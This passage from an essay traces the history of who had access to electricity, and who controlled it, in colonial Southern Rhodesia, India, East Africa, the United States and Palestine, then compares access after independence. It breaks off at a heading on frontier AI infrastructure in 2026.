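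The act also tightened segregation. When Salisbury, the capital, enforced it in July 1947, the authorities moved all Africans into the location, including educated and professional men who had managed to stay in the city. Police raids drove out thousands of women who could not prove that they were married. Because the law sorted people by race regardless of income, it also moved the Africans who could best have afforded an electricity bill.

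Bulawayo ignored the act until after the general strike of 1948. In January 1950 Huggins stopped approving transfers of industrial land in the city until the council built more houses. The council badly wanted industry, so it gave way. Hugh Ashton, an anthropologist the council had hired in 1949 to run African administration, then built several new townships. One of them, Pelandaba, was meant for better-off Africans, but the Land Apportionment Act of 1930 reserved urban land for whites, so its residents held thirty-year leases and did not own the land, even under what Pindula's *Pelandaba* calls the "plushest houses". Another scheme offered ninety-nine-year leases.

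Hutton's thesis on these townships, *Seeing Like a Second City* (2018), warns against reading them either as pure benevolence or as a plot by a single-minded colonial state. Home ownership drew on Africans' own savings and effort, and municipal beer gardens raised revenue, so the council could build without undue cost to white ratepayers or employers. It then described this work in the language of progress. By 1962, in Hutton's account, freehold title had replaced short leases in Bulawayo. From that year the council, which Huggins had once had to coerce, was more liberal than the state and at odds with the new Rhodesian Front government, which wanted to make the cities white again.

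By 1979, a year before independence, 91 per cent of the houses in Salisbury's African townships had electricity, according to Potts and Mutambirwa, who surveyed the city's poorer districts in the 1980s. Access was far wider than in Bulawayo in the 1930s, and the figure shows that colonial Zimbabwe did not keep urban Africans off the grid until independence. In many of the houses, however, the supply was fit only for lighting.

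A supply sufficient only for lamps let a child read in the evening, but it could not run a sewing machine, a welding set or a refrigerator for a small shop, which might have raised the household's income. A township wired only for lamps was likely to keep using little electricity, and its low consumption could then be mistaken for a lack of demand.

A wired house also gave its occupants little security. To rent a family house in Salisbury, a man needed a recognised job and a recognised marriage, which excluded many couples married under customary law. If he lost the job, he could lose the house and its electricity without any action by the electricity department. Potts and Mutambirwa date the first African freehold to the late 1970s, later than Hutton does for Bulawayo, so conditions probably varied between cities. The 91 per cent figure also covers only township houses, so it excludes Africans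 in squatter settlements and in the countryside, where most Africans lived.

By this time, income also divided Africans from one another. Van der Straeten and Hasenöhrl caution that explaining colonial infrastructure by ethnicity alone can hide class and other divisions, and note that unequal systems often continued after independence, with class replacing race. Pelandaba and the higher-income quarter of Salisbury's Highfield township were already moving toward division by class. Race still mattered in the earlier period, when the same rules applied to the broadcaster and the messenger.

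### The Kariba Dam

While Ashton was building townships, the colony's leaders were planning far more electricity than Southern Rhodesia's towns could use. In 1953 Britain joined the colony with Northern Rhodesia and Nyasaland (now Malawi) in the Federation of Rhodesia and Nyasaland. The federation officially stood for partnership between the races, which Huggins, its first prime minister, is remembered for comparing to the partnership between a horse and its rider. Macintyre became finance minister. In 1955 the federal government chose to dam the Zambezi, the river between the two Rhodesias, at the Kariba gorge.

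The power was mainly for the copper mines of Northern Rhodesia's Copperbelt. The mines depended on coal that came by rail from Wankie, in Southern Rhodesia, and in the early 1950s they ran so short of it that they burned wood. Southern Rhodesia's factories and towns were the other large market. High-voltage lines ran north to the mines and south to Salisbury and Bulawayo, and the first power flowed around the beginning of 1960.

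The World Bank lent 80 million dollars for the scheme in 1956, and the copper companies lent £20 million. Electricity sales were to repay the debt, so the bulk customers would pay for the dam. This was sensible finance, and the Palestine Electric Corporation had sought factories and pumps as customers for the same reason. Since a few mines and cities could support the whole project, the planners had no financial need for small African consumers.

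The plans did include Africans as labour. The Rhodesia Herald's *Looking Back* (1956) records that in August 1956 Colonel G. H. Hartley, who ran African administration for the Salisbury council, expected Kariba to bring industry and therefore a big increase in the number of African workers, who would all need housing. Some of the benefit would reach them as wages and some, eventually, as electric light in township houses, so it would go too far to say that the dam was only for whites.

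The dam also made one country dependent on another for power, which was a separate problem from exclusion. The federal government put the power station on the southern bank. The Federation broke up in 1963, Northern Rhodesia became independent as Zambia the next year, and in 1965 the white government in Salisbury declared independence to avoid majority rule. Zambia owned a share in the system and its mines used a large part of the output, but the power station was in territory controlled by a hostile government. Zambia's president, Kenneth Kaunda, asked Britain to send troops to guard the dam. The power kept flowing, but Zambia spent much of the next decade building stations on its own territory, at Kafue and on the northern bank. Even a customer with money, a legal share and plenty of access could not count on the supply while a hostile government controlled the station.

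The dam did the most harm to the Tonga people, who farmed the valley that the reservoir would flood. About 57,000 of them had to move, most from the northern bank. Their farming relied on the river's floods, which left fresh soil and moisture on the plains. Nineteenth-century travellers saw an impressive range of crops there. Mavhunga (2014) suggests thinking of rivers like the Zambezi as sources of energy long before anyone dammed them, through their currents, their floods and their use as transport routes. In that sense the Tonga were already using the river's energy, which the dam took from them and turned into electricity for other people.

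In September 1958, police in the Gwembe valley, on the northern side of the river, shot dead eight villagers who refused to leave. Many families ended up on drier, poorer land, without the riverside gardens that had given them a second harvest. Forty years later, most of the resettled villages still had no mains electricity, although the reservoir that had displaced them fed one of the largest power stations in the region.

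This is harder to classify as exclusion by race than what happened in Bulawayo. No rule barred Tonga farmers from buying electricity. Their villages were small, scattered and short of cash, and a line to them would have failed the ordinary commercial test, as lines to poor rural districts did in many countries. After independence, black governments also left most of the villages unconnected, which suggests that cost was a reason as well as prejudice.

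But the commercial test only describes what a supplier will do if nobody obliges it to do more. The federal government could have included supply to the resettled villages in the cost of the dam, along with land and concrete. It had reason to, since the villagers had given up their land for the scheme. They had almost no say in the decision, because voting rules kept all but a handful of Africans off the electoral rolls. The Bulawayo council turned away people its wires could have reached, whereas the planners at Kariba left out the Tonga earlier, when deciding who was owed what.

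## Supply for an enclave: electricity in colonial India

In colonial India, as in Bulawayo, electricity reached only a small minority, but a large part of that minority was Indian. Ute Hasenöhrl, van der Straeten's co-author, calls this kind of supply enclave electrification. Companies and governments wired pockets of wealth, administration and industry and left out the country around them. The historian Animesh Chatterjee notes in *New Wine in New Bottles* (2018), an article on electricity and class in India, that Hasenöhrl applies the term to the whole British Empire between 1880 and 1930. The term describes where the wires ran, but not who lived inside the enclave or what kept everyone else out.

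Race alone cannot explain how electricity was supplied in colonial India. Europeans were too few to provide enough demand for a city's network, since fewer than 200,000 of them lived among some 350 million people in 1931. The company that supplied Calcutta sold 100 million units in 1925, according to an engineer quoted in Suvobrata Sarkar's *Electrification* (2020), and jute mills and trams were taking a growing share. That was more than forty times what the Palestine Electric Corporation sold the following year. The British never granted a single concession for the whole country. Provincial governments controlled electricity in the areas under direct British rule, while Indian princes made their own arrangements under British supervision. Wealthy Indians invested in power stations, which hardly any Arabs in Palestine or Africans in Bulawayo could afford to do.

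### What historians disagree about

Srinivasa Rao and John Lourdusamy give the harshest account, in *Colonialism and the development of electricity* (2010), a study of the Madras Presidency, a large southern province. According to Chatterjee, they argue that electricity helped sustain British power by driving other industries and technical projects. They also say that the government used it only to maintain that power and to give the colonists a more sophisticated life than their subjects. Chatterjee says Sarkar's earlier work on Calcutta takes a similar view, that the government used electricity only for administration, the army and industry.

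The political scientist Sunila Kale doubts that the government had any single purpose. She argues in *Structures of Power* (2014) that India's electricity systems differed in fuel, ownership and use because provinces and princes made the decisions. Officials, engineers and politicians then fought over what the state should do for industry. Kale contrasts this with the railways and canals, where the colonial state had a much more uniform idea of development.

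Chatterjee objects instead that the claim that electricity served only the rulers does not explain why some middle-class Indian homes had it while others in the same city did not. He thinks the difference came from quarrels among middle-class Indians about how Western to become, and from promoters' efforts to sell to those who were willing.

Much of the disagreement is over the word "only". Rao and Lourdusamy have good evidence about what officials cared for. *Contested Nightscapes* (Hasenöhrl, 2019), a history of lighting in Bombay, describes how the viceroy lit the European camp with more than a hundred arc lamps and 9,300 bulbs at the Imperial Durbar of 1903, held in Delhi to celebrate the new king-emperor. But evidence of officials' motives doesn't show who bought the electricity. Commercial supply in Calcutta began in 1899, and each new household at first needed the Bengal government's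 approval. Citing Sarkar, Hasenöhrl says that Indian applicants flooded the department responsible. Sarkar's later book also describes Indian entrepreneurs who entered the electrical business, according to Roy's *Book Review* (2020). By 1947 Indians were so prominent among the country's engineers that they could lobby for public investment in technical education. In Sarkar's account, then, Indians in colonial Calcutta bought, sold and worked with electricity.

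According to *Electricity, politics and regional economic imbalance in Madras Presidency, 1900-1947* (2010), Indians in Madras wanted electricity for their own purposes, which clashed with the government's priorities, and local politicians and engineers also disagreed among themselves.

### The search for customers

Early power stations in India badly needed customers to spread their fixed costs. John Willoughby Meares, the engineer in charge of the Sidrapong hydroelectric plant at Darjeeling, made this point to students near Calcutta in 1900. His own plant, which the town had installed in 1897 for 160,000 rupees, was still running at a loss in 1904, when the town had to borrow another 60,000 rupees to stop part of the works from slipping down the hillside.

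Chatterjee links such losses to Indian opposition to electric machinery in factories. This explanation is doubtful for Darjeeling, a hill resort where British officials spent the summer. A plant built largely for lighting would have had a low load factor there whatever factory owners thought.

Electric street lighting did no better. Bombay's municipal corporation set aside 30,000 rupees for a trial of electric lamps, although the newspaper *Kaiser-i-Hind* insisted the city was "quite content with her gas-light". The trial failed, and experts suggested trying oil and improved gas burners. Chatterjee dates the decision to 1893, but the newspaper reports he cites run from July 1890 to February 1893, so the trial had probably failed by then. In Calcutta, the Government of Bengal ended years of argument in late 1909 by choosing gas for the streets. Colonial rule is not needed to explain either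 choice, since gas was cheaper and more reliable, and Berlin did not switch to electric street lighting on a large scale until after the Second World War.

Some Indian industrialists were also hostile to electricity. In 1892 *Kaiser-i-Hind* called the electrification of industry "the most suicidal step in the history of the industry". As late as 1915, the electrical engineer H. R. Speyer complained that mill, factory and colliery owners opposed its use. He also blamed foreign competitors, and supply companies that preferred lighting streets to serving factories.

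Hasenöhrl says nearly the opposite, that Indian demand far exceeded supply from the beginning and that Bombay's mills were eager for electric power to keep up with British competitors. The two accounts partly concern different years. *Kaiser-i-Hind* was writing when Bombay had no reliable supply, while Hasenöhrl's source on the mills is a 1912 book celebrating a new hydroelectric scheme. Speyer belonged to a profession that wanted to sell machinery. Kale says that many of Bombay's early utilities failed because of poor financing, weak demand and expensive fuel. Many mill owners probably refused electricity while it was expensive and unreliable, then bought it once it became cheaper and more reliable.

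Few factories bought electricity, so promoters turned to Indian middle-class homes. In 1895 the inventor of an electric fan pointed out that it would give the supply company a daytime load, when its machines otherwise stood idle. Fan advertisements showed British gentlemen enjoying the breeze in elegant rooms, offering Indian buyers a style of life as well as cool air. Chatterjee argues that colonial officials also wanted to create Westernised intermediaries who would help them rule. The evidence for the commercial motive is stronger, because the engineers openly discussed their need for load.

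Many nationalists wanted to keep Western ways out of the Indian home, even if they accepted them elsewhere. In Amarendranath Datta's satire *Majā* (1900), a Western-educated girl demands an electric light in her room, which the audience is meant to see as a sign that the household order is collapsing. In another Bengali farce, described in Chatterjee's *Eating Electricity and Delivering India*, a scientist boasts that he eats electricity twice a day and will use it to abolish caste and give India a parliament.

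Resistance also came through the Swadeshi movement, which urged Indians to buy Indian goods and boycott British ones. The movement helped to defeat one of three attempts to electrify Benares between 1903 and 1919. Disputes with local authorities and the First World War ended the other two. Unlike the people of Nablus, Indians who objected to a British supplier could sometimes hope for an Indian one.

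### The Bombay monopoly and the Tatas

Bombay's first two electricity companies went bankrupt, and a small municipal plant built in 1894 kept breaking down. In 1905 the city gave a British firm, the Bombay Electric Supply and Tramways Company (BEST), the exclusive right to distribute electricity there. BEST used most of its output to run trams and had little left for homes and businesses. Up to this point Bombay resembled Palestine, where a monopolist also left willing customers without a legal alternative.

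Sir George Clarke, who became governor of Bombay in 1907, found a way round the monopoly by encouraging the Tatas, a family of Indian industrialists, to bring hydroelectric power from the mountains east of the city. They received a licence in 1907 and opened the station in 1915, using only Indian capital. To protect BEST, the authorities allowed the Tatas to supply only customers who used more than 500,000 units a year, a threshold that a cotton mill could meet but an ordinary household could not. That is equivalent to using 57 kilowatts continuously, and is more than a fifth of everything the Palestine Electric Corporation sold in 1926.

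Like the exemptions in Transjordan, this arrangement shows that a colonial government could loosen an exclusivity clause when it wanted to. In Bombay it did so for the Tatas, one of the richest families in India. But even Jamsetji Tata, the founder of the business, had applied unsuccessfully in 1875 for the right to use a waterfall in central India.

The scheme worked so well that in 1925 BEST stopped generating and bought its power from the Tatas. Its customers increased from 107 in 1905 to 12,041 in 1918 and 65,412 in 1935. Hasenöhrl compares the last figure with a population of about 1.4 million and concludes that about 4.5 per cent of residents had legal access. This is probably too low, because one account could serve a whole family. At five people per account, the share would have been about 23 per cent, but some accounts must have belonged to shops and offices. Most people in Bombay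 went without electricity by either estimate, although an English newspaper editor thought it perhaps the most completely electrified city in Asia.

Some people took electricity illegally by tapping the wires or tampering with the meters. In 1922 members of India's upper house heard that the law against this was not very effective, because it was usually impossible to prove who had made the connection.

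### Public power in the south

Mysore, an Indian-ruled princely state in the south, began generating electricity at its own power station at the Sivasamudram falls on the Kaveri river in 1902. It sent the power about ninety miles to the Kolar gold fields, which a British firm managed. Bangalore, the state's largest city, got electricity in 1905. Mysore city, the royal capital, followed on 26 September 1908, when the maharaja switched on twenty-one lamps in front of the old palace, according to Business Standard's *Power distributor marks century with laser show*. *The coming of electricity* (Pani, Radhakrishna and Bhat, 2010) credits a succession of chief ministers and the royal family with Bangalore's modernisation.

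A private company would probably have connected the mines first too, because they needed power day and night and could pay for it. Public ownership kept the profits in the state and let its ministers decide where to extend the lines next, but it did not give the poor priority.

In 1923 the Madras government borrowed the chief electrical inspector of neighbouring Mysore, S. G. Forbes, for six weeks to survey Madras's hydroelectric potential, as Ramesh describes in *Planning the "Economy"*. In the 1930s it opened large stations at Pykara and Mettur. By 1944 Bengal, Bombay, Madras and Mysore together had 67 per cent of India's generating capacity, according to Sreekumar and Chitnis's *Political Narrative on the Electricity Sector by an Outsider*, a review of Kale's book *Electrifying India*. The same four territories had about 35 per cent of the population in the 1941 census. Public power stations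 on the Mysore model were not yet typical. Even in 1951, public utilities produced only a third of India's electricity.

These figures support Kale's argument about variety. Bengal relied on coal and a private company, Bombay on the Tatas' hydropower from rain in the hills, and Mysore on river hydropower run by its own officials. The regions differed less in who was connected, which capacity figures do little to show. Sandwell and Harrison Moore (2018), in *Off-Grid Empire*, a survey of rural energy in Britain and its empire, write that almost all of rural India remained unconnected long after supply had reached middle-class homes in the towns. So much the same people went without electricity across most of the country, even though there was no single colonial plan for supply.

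### The fan and the punkah

Before electric fans, well-off households in India kept cool with punkahs, large fans that a servant called a punkah-wallah worked by pulling a rope, often all night. Some Europeans beat these men for falling asleep, and some of the men died. In 1893–94 newspapers followed the case of Private Rigby, a British soldier who struck a punkah-wallah several times and killed him. The magistrate let him off because the victim had an enlarged spleen, which the blows had burst. Promoters of electricity then recommended the electric fan as a way to prevent such incidents.

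The electric fan spared punkah-wallahs beatings but also took away their wages. Middle-class Indian families employed these servants, as Europeans did, so a Calcutta lawyer who bought a fan also did without the man who pulled the rope. Meares made another argument that appealed to both Indian and European employers, that servants stole lamp oil but could not easily steal and sell electric current.

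The lawyer was more powerful than his servant. He had money, a house he could wire and a newspaper that might print his complaints. But he was also a colonial subject, who could use electricity but had no control over it. The government decided who received a licence, and a British company might own the wires in his street. An industrialist such as Tata had more influence but still needed a British governor's approval. In India, electricity users were a wider group than the owners of the supply. Both groups included Indians, but the authority to license stayed mostly with the British.

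Indian ownership did not protect poorer Indians either. In the early 1920s, villagers at Mulshi, near Poona, campaigned unsuccessfully to stop Tata, an Indian company, from flooding their land for a reservoir. Like the Tonga at Kariba, they lost their homes so that other people could have electricity.

Hasenöhrl concludes that wealth, status and race together decided who got modern lighting in Bombay, and that race mattered less there than in Rhodesia. Van der Straeten and Hasenöhrl mention caste as another possible division, but Bombay's customer totals do not show whether caste mattered.

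Class and distance from a city explain more about who got electricity in colonial India than race does. Rural areas in Britain and Canada also got electricity later than cities. But the colonial government could have subsidised rural supply, as independent India eventually did on its way to near-universal access. Before 1940, Britain committed little of its own money to such projects in its colonies.

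Race mattered more where the government paid for the lighting. In 1921 the army extended free lighting to the barracks of Indian soldiers in India, but the Government of India delayed the change for years. The viceroy, Lord Irwin, wrote privately in 1927 that few recruits had known more than minimal lighting in their villages and that they would probably not read much even with electric light. Officials in London wanted to electrify British and Indian barracks at the same time to avoid accusations of favouritism. The Government of India suggested giving Indian units the second-hand oil lamps that British soldiers no longer needed. The same employer would have paid for lighting both groups' barracks, so neither class nor the cost of a long rural line explains the difference.

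Gandhi, the most radical Indian critic of electrification, was less concerned with who had been left out than with the concentration of control. In 1934 he objected that supplying power to countless workplaces from one centre "would place such limitless power in one human agency" that he dreaded to think of it. He imagined depending on that agency for light, water and even air. By then Bombay ran largely on power from stations that Indian investors had built, and his objection applied to those investors as much as to any British company.

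## Did colonial rule cause the exclusion, and did it last?

Electricity suppliers wire rich streets before poor ones under most kinds of government, so colonial rule may have had less to do with the exclusion in Palestine, Southern Rhodesia and India than it appears from the record. Testing this requires estimating how much of the exclusion the cost of lines would have caused without colonial rule.

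### What cost can explain

Suppose a company builds a line along a street for £1,000 and has to recover 10 per cent of that, or £100, every year. If forty households use 100 units each a year, the £100 is spread over 4,000 units and adds 2.5p to the price of each. If only ten households live there and they use 25 units each, it is spread over 250 units and adds 40p to each. Hardly anyone in the poorer street will pay a line charge sixteen times as high as in the richer one, so the company leaves them unconnected, even if it has no prejudice against them.

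Suppose another street has forty households that would each use 100 units, and the company refuses to supply them. The line would add 2.5p a unit there too, so cost cannot explain the refusal.

Real cases are rarely so clear-cut. Bulawayo comes closest to exclusion based on race alone, because its council discouraged Africans from using electricity on racial grounds, but many of those households were probably too poor to cover the cost of a line. Nablus had too little demand to justify a line, but the company had often disregarded low demand elsewhere.

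The arithmetic also treats the number of households and their consumption as fixed, although colonial governments influenced both. Southern Rhodesia's land and housing laws controlled where Africans could live and what they could build. *Measuring progress in megawatt* (van der Straeten 2021), a study of electricity in East Africa, reports that a binder twine factory in Tanganyika, now mainland Tanzania, had to close in 1936 after British rope and twine makers protested. The colony thereby lost a possible steady customer for electricity. A company that looked only at cost could therefore pass on the effects of colonial policy without a racial policy of its own. Comparing prices can reveal discrimination by a supplier, but it would miss a government's role in keeping people too poor to be worth supplying.

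### American farms

In the United States, a very wide gap opened between town and farm, though no colonial power ruled the people left out. By 1930 nearly nine in ten homes in towns and villages had electricity, but only about one farm in ten did, according to *Electrifying Rural America* (2020), an article in the Richmond Federal Reserve's magazine *Econ Focus*. In 1935 the farm figure was still only 10.9 per cent. Companies willing to serve farmers usually charged them $2,000 to $3,000 a mile to build the line, and then charged more per unit than in town, according to *Rural Lines—USA*, the federal Rural Electrification Administration's own history. In Minnesota, farms connected to a power station paid 10 to 15 cents a unit for lighting, which many families could not afford in the Depression, according to the Minnesota Historical Society's *Rural Electrification Administration in Minnesota*.

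Distance and thin demand account for much of this, but the cost estimates came from the companies. Morris Cooke, an engineer advising New York's power authority, added up the labour and materials himself and reported in 1933 that rural lines could cost $300 to $1,500 a mile less than the companies claimed. In the invented example, the ten poor households would still pay 20p a unit for the line if its cost were halved, so cheaper building would have helped many farms but not all.

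Two years later a committee of private utilities told Cooke, who now headed the new federal agency, that "very few farms requiring electricity for major farm operations" lacked it. At the time 89 per cent of farms had no supply from a power station. Cooke turned down the committee's plan for spending the agency's money, saying he already had many sound projects to fund, a large share of them from public bodies and farm cooperatives. In his first radio message as the agency's head, he called it "sheer nonsense" to say that farmers could not afford electricity, because for every farm that had it in the Mississippi Valley, seven had cars and four had telephones. The agency's history naturally favours his view, but the economic historian John Neufeld, cited in Econ Focus, also partly blames the companies. By the 1930s large holding companies owned many of the utilities, which no longer had to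 compete with one another for territory.

Access to electricity also varied widely within the United States. In 1935, 47.5 per cent of farms in Washington state had electricity, compared with 5.5 per cent in Montana, according to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council. A wide gap is therefore poor evidence of colonial rule by itself, and so is a monopolist's indifference to people who live far apart.

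Many Americans left without electricity had political influence that colonial subjects lacked. Farmers had allies in Congress, which from 1936 backed cheap federal loans for rural lines, and by the mid-1950s farms had nearly caught up with cities. Black farmers in the South, most of whom could not vote, had far less influence. Africans in Bulawayo could not vote for the council that ran their electricity supply, and Mandate Palestine had no elected legislature where Arabs could challenge Rutenberg's concession. The United States was also much richer than any of the colonies, so voting rights cannot explain all of the difference in how fast electricity spread.

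### Was electricity a "tool of empire"?

Headrick argued in 1981 that steamboats, machine guns and communications networks made conquest cheaper, and so influenced when and where Europeans expanded. In a sequel, *The Tentacles of Progress* (1988), he attributed the later poverty of Africa and Asia partly to Europeans bringing equipment and experts to the colonies without passing on the skills.

Critics object that this account treats colonised people as passive and the colonisers as united. Van der Straeten and Hasenöhrl cite Maurits Ertsen's work on the Gezira cotton scheme in Sudan, which earlier writers had described as a model of central control. Ertsen found that officials, the company, its inspectors and the tenants constantly bargained over how the scheme ran. Van der Straeten and Hasenöhrl also cite David Sunderland's study of the Crown Agents, who oversaw building projects for the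 Colonial Office. Sunderland found that problems all along the chain from London to the engineers on site often led to expensive and sometimes shoddy work.

Electricity in East Africa fits Headrick's thesis even less well. *Transmitting Development* (van der Straeten, 2023) shows that Britain mostly left electricity to private firms in Kenya, Uganda and Tanganyika. In the 1920s the British government guaranteed £10 million of loans for East African railways, harbours and roads, but none for electricity. When a British company manager urged the Colonial Office to survey the empire's rivers for hydropower, an official remarked, "First of all, find something for which we want the power." Uganda had no electricity for sale until 1938, when two small diesel generators began to supply Kampala and Jinja.

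The main supplier, the East African Power and Lighting Company, answered to shareholders in London who wanted high returns and small, safe investments. It served pockets of European and Indian customers and expanded slowly. Van der Straeten concludes that until the Second World War this company policy did more than official ideas about race to keep Africans off the grid. Europeans complained about the company too. Sisal growers called it a "monopoly without control", and settlers too far from the lines could not get connected. In the mid-1940s Kenya's government electrical engineer calculated that the company made larger profits than other utilities in the empire and paid most of them out as dividends.

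Tanganyika modelled its electricity law on the Palestine ordinance, and its attorney-general complained that this favoured private companies. The rules in East Africa also included a "non-discrimination" clause, which required the company to treat customers alike if they used similar amounts of electricity and lived at a similar distance from the grid. In 1937 its managers discussed a "special rate for natives" in Dar es Salaam, but realised they would have to offer it to Europeans and Asians who used equally little. They calculated that they would need to connect 100 African homes to make up the loss, and dropped the idea. Because poverty and race overlapped closely, a rule that ignored race gave the company a reason not to serve Africans. The company did not try special African tariffs until the mid-1950s.

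This is strong evidence against the idea that Britain planned electricity as an instrument of rule in East Africa. It is weaker evidence against the claim that electricity added to the dominance of the people who had it, since a grid can have that effect without anyone planning it. Colonial governments had also granted the monopolies, and their building zones in Nairobi and Dar es Salaam largely determined which houses could have a connection. But electricity probably added little to that dominance, because most of the power stations were small diesel or steam plants whose customers mainly wanted light. The sisal estates of northern Tanganyika gained more. In 1931 a subsidiary of the company began building a dam on the Pangani river, after the estates had promised to replace their engines with electric ones.

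The search for electricity demand could even work in Africans' favour. In 1954 Uganda's government opened a £21 million dam at Owen Falls, on the Nile, hoping that cheap power would attract industry. Too few factories came, so the state utility made the first systematic attempts to connect Africans. Africans still made up a negligible share of customers when colonial rule ended.

In Southern Nigeria, also under British rule, Africans were excluded less than in Bulawayo. *A Socioeconomic History of Electrification in Southern Nigeria*, a 2020 Cambridge doctoral thesis, finds that Africans took part in producing and using electricity from the 1890s, influenced legislation and worked in the colonial service. The Native Authorities, the local bodies through which Britain governed, invested directly in supply. From the 1930s, if not earlier, government tariffs and rising wages let ordinary townspeople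 afford electricity. Southern Nigeria had no large settler population to serve first, and Africans there had some influence over the government. Colonial rule alone was therefore not enough to cause exclusion as thorough as Bulawayo's.

### After independence

India has gone furthest towards ending the exclusion, but slowly. Almost all of the countryside was off the grid at independence in 1947. In the 2011 census, 67 per cent of households lit their homes with electricity, with 93 per cent doing so in towns and 55 per cent in rural areas. A national programme that began in 2017 connected most of the rest, and the World Bank estimates that about 99 per cent of the population had access by the early 2020s. Rural Indians could vote for almost all of this period, but the vote did not bring them electricity as quickly as it seems to have done for American farmers.

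In Zimbabwe, which became independent in 1980, the gap between town and countryside has narrowed but remains wide. The share of households with electricity rose from 28 per cent in 1992 to 52 per cent in 2020, according to EPPSA (2023), a research project on energy poverty in southern Africa. In towns it stayed at around 85 per cent, while in the countryside it rose from 3 to 37 per cent.

More recent figures differ. The 2022 census found that 62 per cent of Zimbabweans had electricity, nearly half of them from off-grid sources, while the government's electrification strategy gives 41 per cent. Both figures appear in the energy plan described in Energy News Network's *Zimbabwe electricity access target rises to 520,000 connections annually* (2026). The plan also counts 1.76 million households with a supply at the end of 2024 and 2.55 million without, which again works out at 41 per cent.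 The UNCDF, a United Nations development fund, gives about 40 per cent for the country and 16 per cent for rural areas.

The share of households with a connection may now be falling, because Zimbabwe gains about 118,000 households a year and connects only 40,000 to 60,000. The government has promised to connect 520,000 a year until 2030, roughly ten times the present rate. A connection also does not guarantee a usable supply. In 2024 only about one Zimbabwean in seven had reliable power from the national utility, according to Afrobarometer's *Zimbabweans grow increasingly dissatisfied with government's provision of electricity*.

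Zimbabwe's energy minister has traced the rural gap to a time when towns, commercial farms and mines had modern energy and villages did not, according to the Bulawayo news site CITE. The pattern on the map supports this explanation, but governments since 1980 have had more than four decades to change it, and the economy collapsed in the 2000s. Ethiopia, which Italy occupied for only about five years, also has tens of millions of people without electricity. The World Bank's *Accelerating universal energy access* (2026) reports that more than 560 million of the 655 million people without electricity live in sub-Saharan Africa. Poverty and scattered settlement keep people across the region off the grid, whatever their country's colonial history.

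Tanzania shows how colonial ways of planning could outlast colonial rule. Its first government promised to put villagers at the centre of development and gradually nationalised electricity. Yet in 1990, nearly thirty years after independence, less than 1 per cent of rural people had a connection. Van der Straeten attributes this partly to reliance on foreign money and expertise. The government wanted dams that would irrigate farmland as well as generate power, but in the 1960s the World Bank came to prefer dams built only for power, whose output economists could measure. The state utility then planned a centralised grid that suited cities better than villages. Van der Straeten and Hasenöhrl add that many former colonial experts kept working in the industry as consultants, and that new governments often adopted their predecessors' plans.

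### Palestinian access and Israeli control

Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza gained almost universal access to electricity while losing control over it. After 1948 nearly a dozen companies supplied the West Bank under Jordanian rule, and towns in Gaza, then under Egypt, bought their own generators. Israel captured both territories in 1967, and that November a military order put their electricity systems under Israeli control. According to MERIP, the army then refused most requests to build new equipment unless it connected to the grid of the Israel Electric Corporation, the successor to Rutenberg's company. The largest Palestinian supplier, the Jerusalem District Electricity Company, generated about 60 per cent of its power in the mid-1970s and about 3 per cent by 1986. It bought the rest from the Israeli company, which took over the municipal systems of Nablus and Jenin in 1986.

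In the mid-1970s two-thirds of Palestinians in the West Bank and three-quarters in Gaza had no electricity, but by 2000 more than 99 per cent had it. Connecting towns to a large grid may have had a commercial motive, since a grid can usually supply a small town more cheaply than the town's own diesel engines can, but cheap power does not require a ban on building local power plants. MERIP, which is highly critical of Israel, quotes the scholars Lior Herman and Itay Fischhendler, who found that Israel wanted to control generation and transmission to preserve Palestinian dependence even after a Palestinian state was established.

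The dependence has proved hard to undo. A 2018 agreement put the Palestinian Authority, which governs parts of the West Bank, in charge of distributing electricity there. A Palestinian statement welcomed it as the end of "complete Israeli control", but the Authority's transmission company still had to buy its power from the Israeli electric company, as The Algemeiner's *Israel to Shift West Bank Power Supply to Palestinian Authority* (2018) reported. The Israeli company later imposed three-hour cuts, affecting about 130,000 people around Ramallah and Bethlehem, to press for payment of $519 million. At the time it supplied over 95 per cent of the West Bank's electricity, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israeli Electric Company Ends Power Cuts to West Bank*.

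Israel can also collect debts without cutting off supply. It collects customs duties and some other taxes on the Authority's behalf, and deducts from this revenue what Palestinian utilities owe to Israeli electricity and water suppliers. According to MAS (2026), a Palestinian economic research institute, the Authority received no more than 2 billion shekels of this revenue in 2025 after these deductions and other withholdings, about 19 per cent of what it was due.

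Gaza has suffered the most from this dependence. On 8 October 2023, the day after Hamas attacked Israel, Israel cut off the electricity it supplied, and Gaza's own power station ran out of imported fuel within days. An Israeli minister said the cut-off would last until Hamas released its hostages. The power station has not run since, according to the official Palestinian news agency WAFA, which put the remaining supply at 30 megawatts from temporary generators, against demand of about 600. Repairs have been piecemeal, and Middle East Monitor's *Palestinian authority restores power to Gaza desalination plant* (2026) reported one in November 2026.

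Solar panels can partly reduce dependence on Israel, because their owners need neither imported fuel nor an Israeli power line. They supplied up to 12 per cent of Gaza's electricity before the war, which damaged many of them. Israeli authorities often confiscate or destroy panels in the West Bank. An Irish consultancy has nonetheless completed a feasibility study for two large solar and battery systems there, according to The Irish Times' *Irish company at centre of large energy project for West Bank* (2026).

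### Reflecting power, adding to it and fixing it in place

A grid reflects power when its lines go to people who are already advantaged. It adds to a group's power when the group gains an advantage it would not have had without the grid. It entrenches power when the advantage outlasts the conditions that produced it.

The grids in India and East Africa mostly reflected existing wealth and political influence. Indian lawyers and mill owners got electricity because they were rich, and they were still subject to British officials after they had it. East African settlers had a good deal of political influence but could not make the electricity company do what they wanted.

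Palestine is the strongest case of a grid adding to a group's power. Cheap electricity made irrigation profitable for farmers who already had capital, and British planners cited patterns of electricity consumption when they drew a border. Van der Straeten, drawing on Shamir, notes that the electricity company's sales figures helped people think of a separate "Jewish economy" and made the Arab economy, which used less machinery, harder to see. In Kenya, the government's engineer used the same kind of figures to attack the power company.

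For Bulawayo the case is plausible, but nobody has estimated what Africans there lost by going without electricity. American research suggests that such losses can be large. One study cited by Econ Focus estimated that electricity was worth about 24 per cent of a typical farm's yearly income to the farmer. Africans in Bulawayo would probably have gained less, because economists credit much of the American success to loans for wiring and appliances, and few Africans there could have borrowed to buy machines.

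Zimbabwe offers some support for the idea that a grid preserves existing patterns of access, since its towns have remained far better supplied than its villages after colonial rule. But settlers no longer dominate the grid, and the townspeople who inherited the advantage are mostly black.

In the West Bank and Gaza, one side's dominance over electricity supply has lasted, but not only because of the grid built during the Mandate. Nablus ran its own system for years before 1967. Israel was an obvious supplier because it had inherited a large network, and military rule then closed off most of the alternatives. No group in any of these places kept control of electricity through the grid alone after losing the power to govern.

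## Who owns frontier AI infrastructure in 2026, and who can use it

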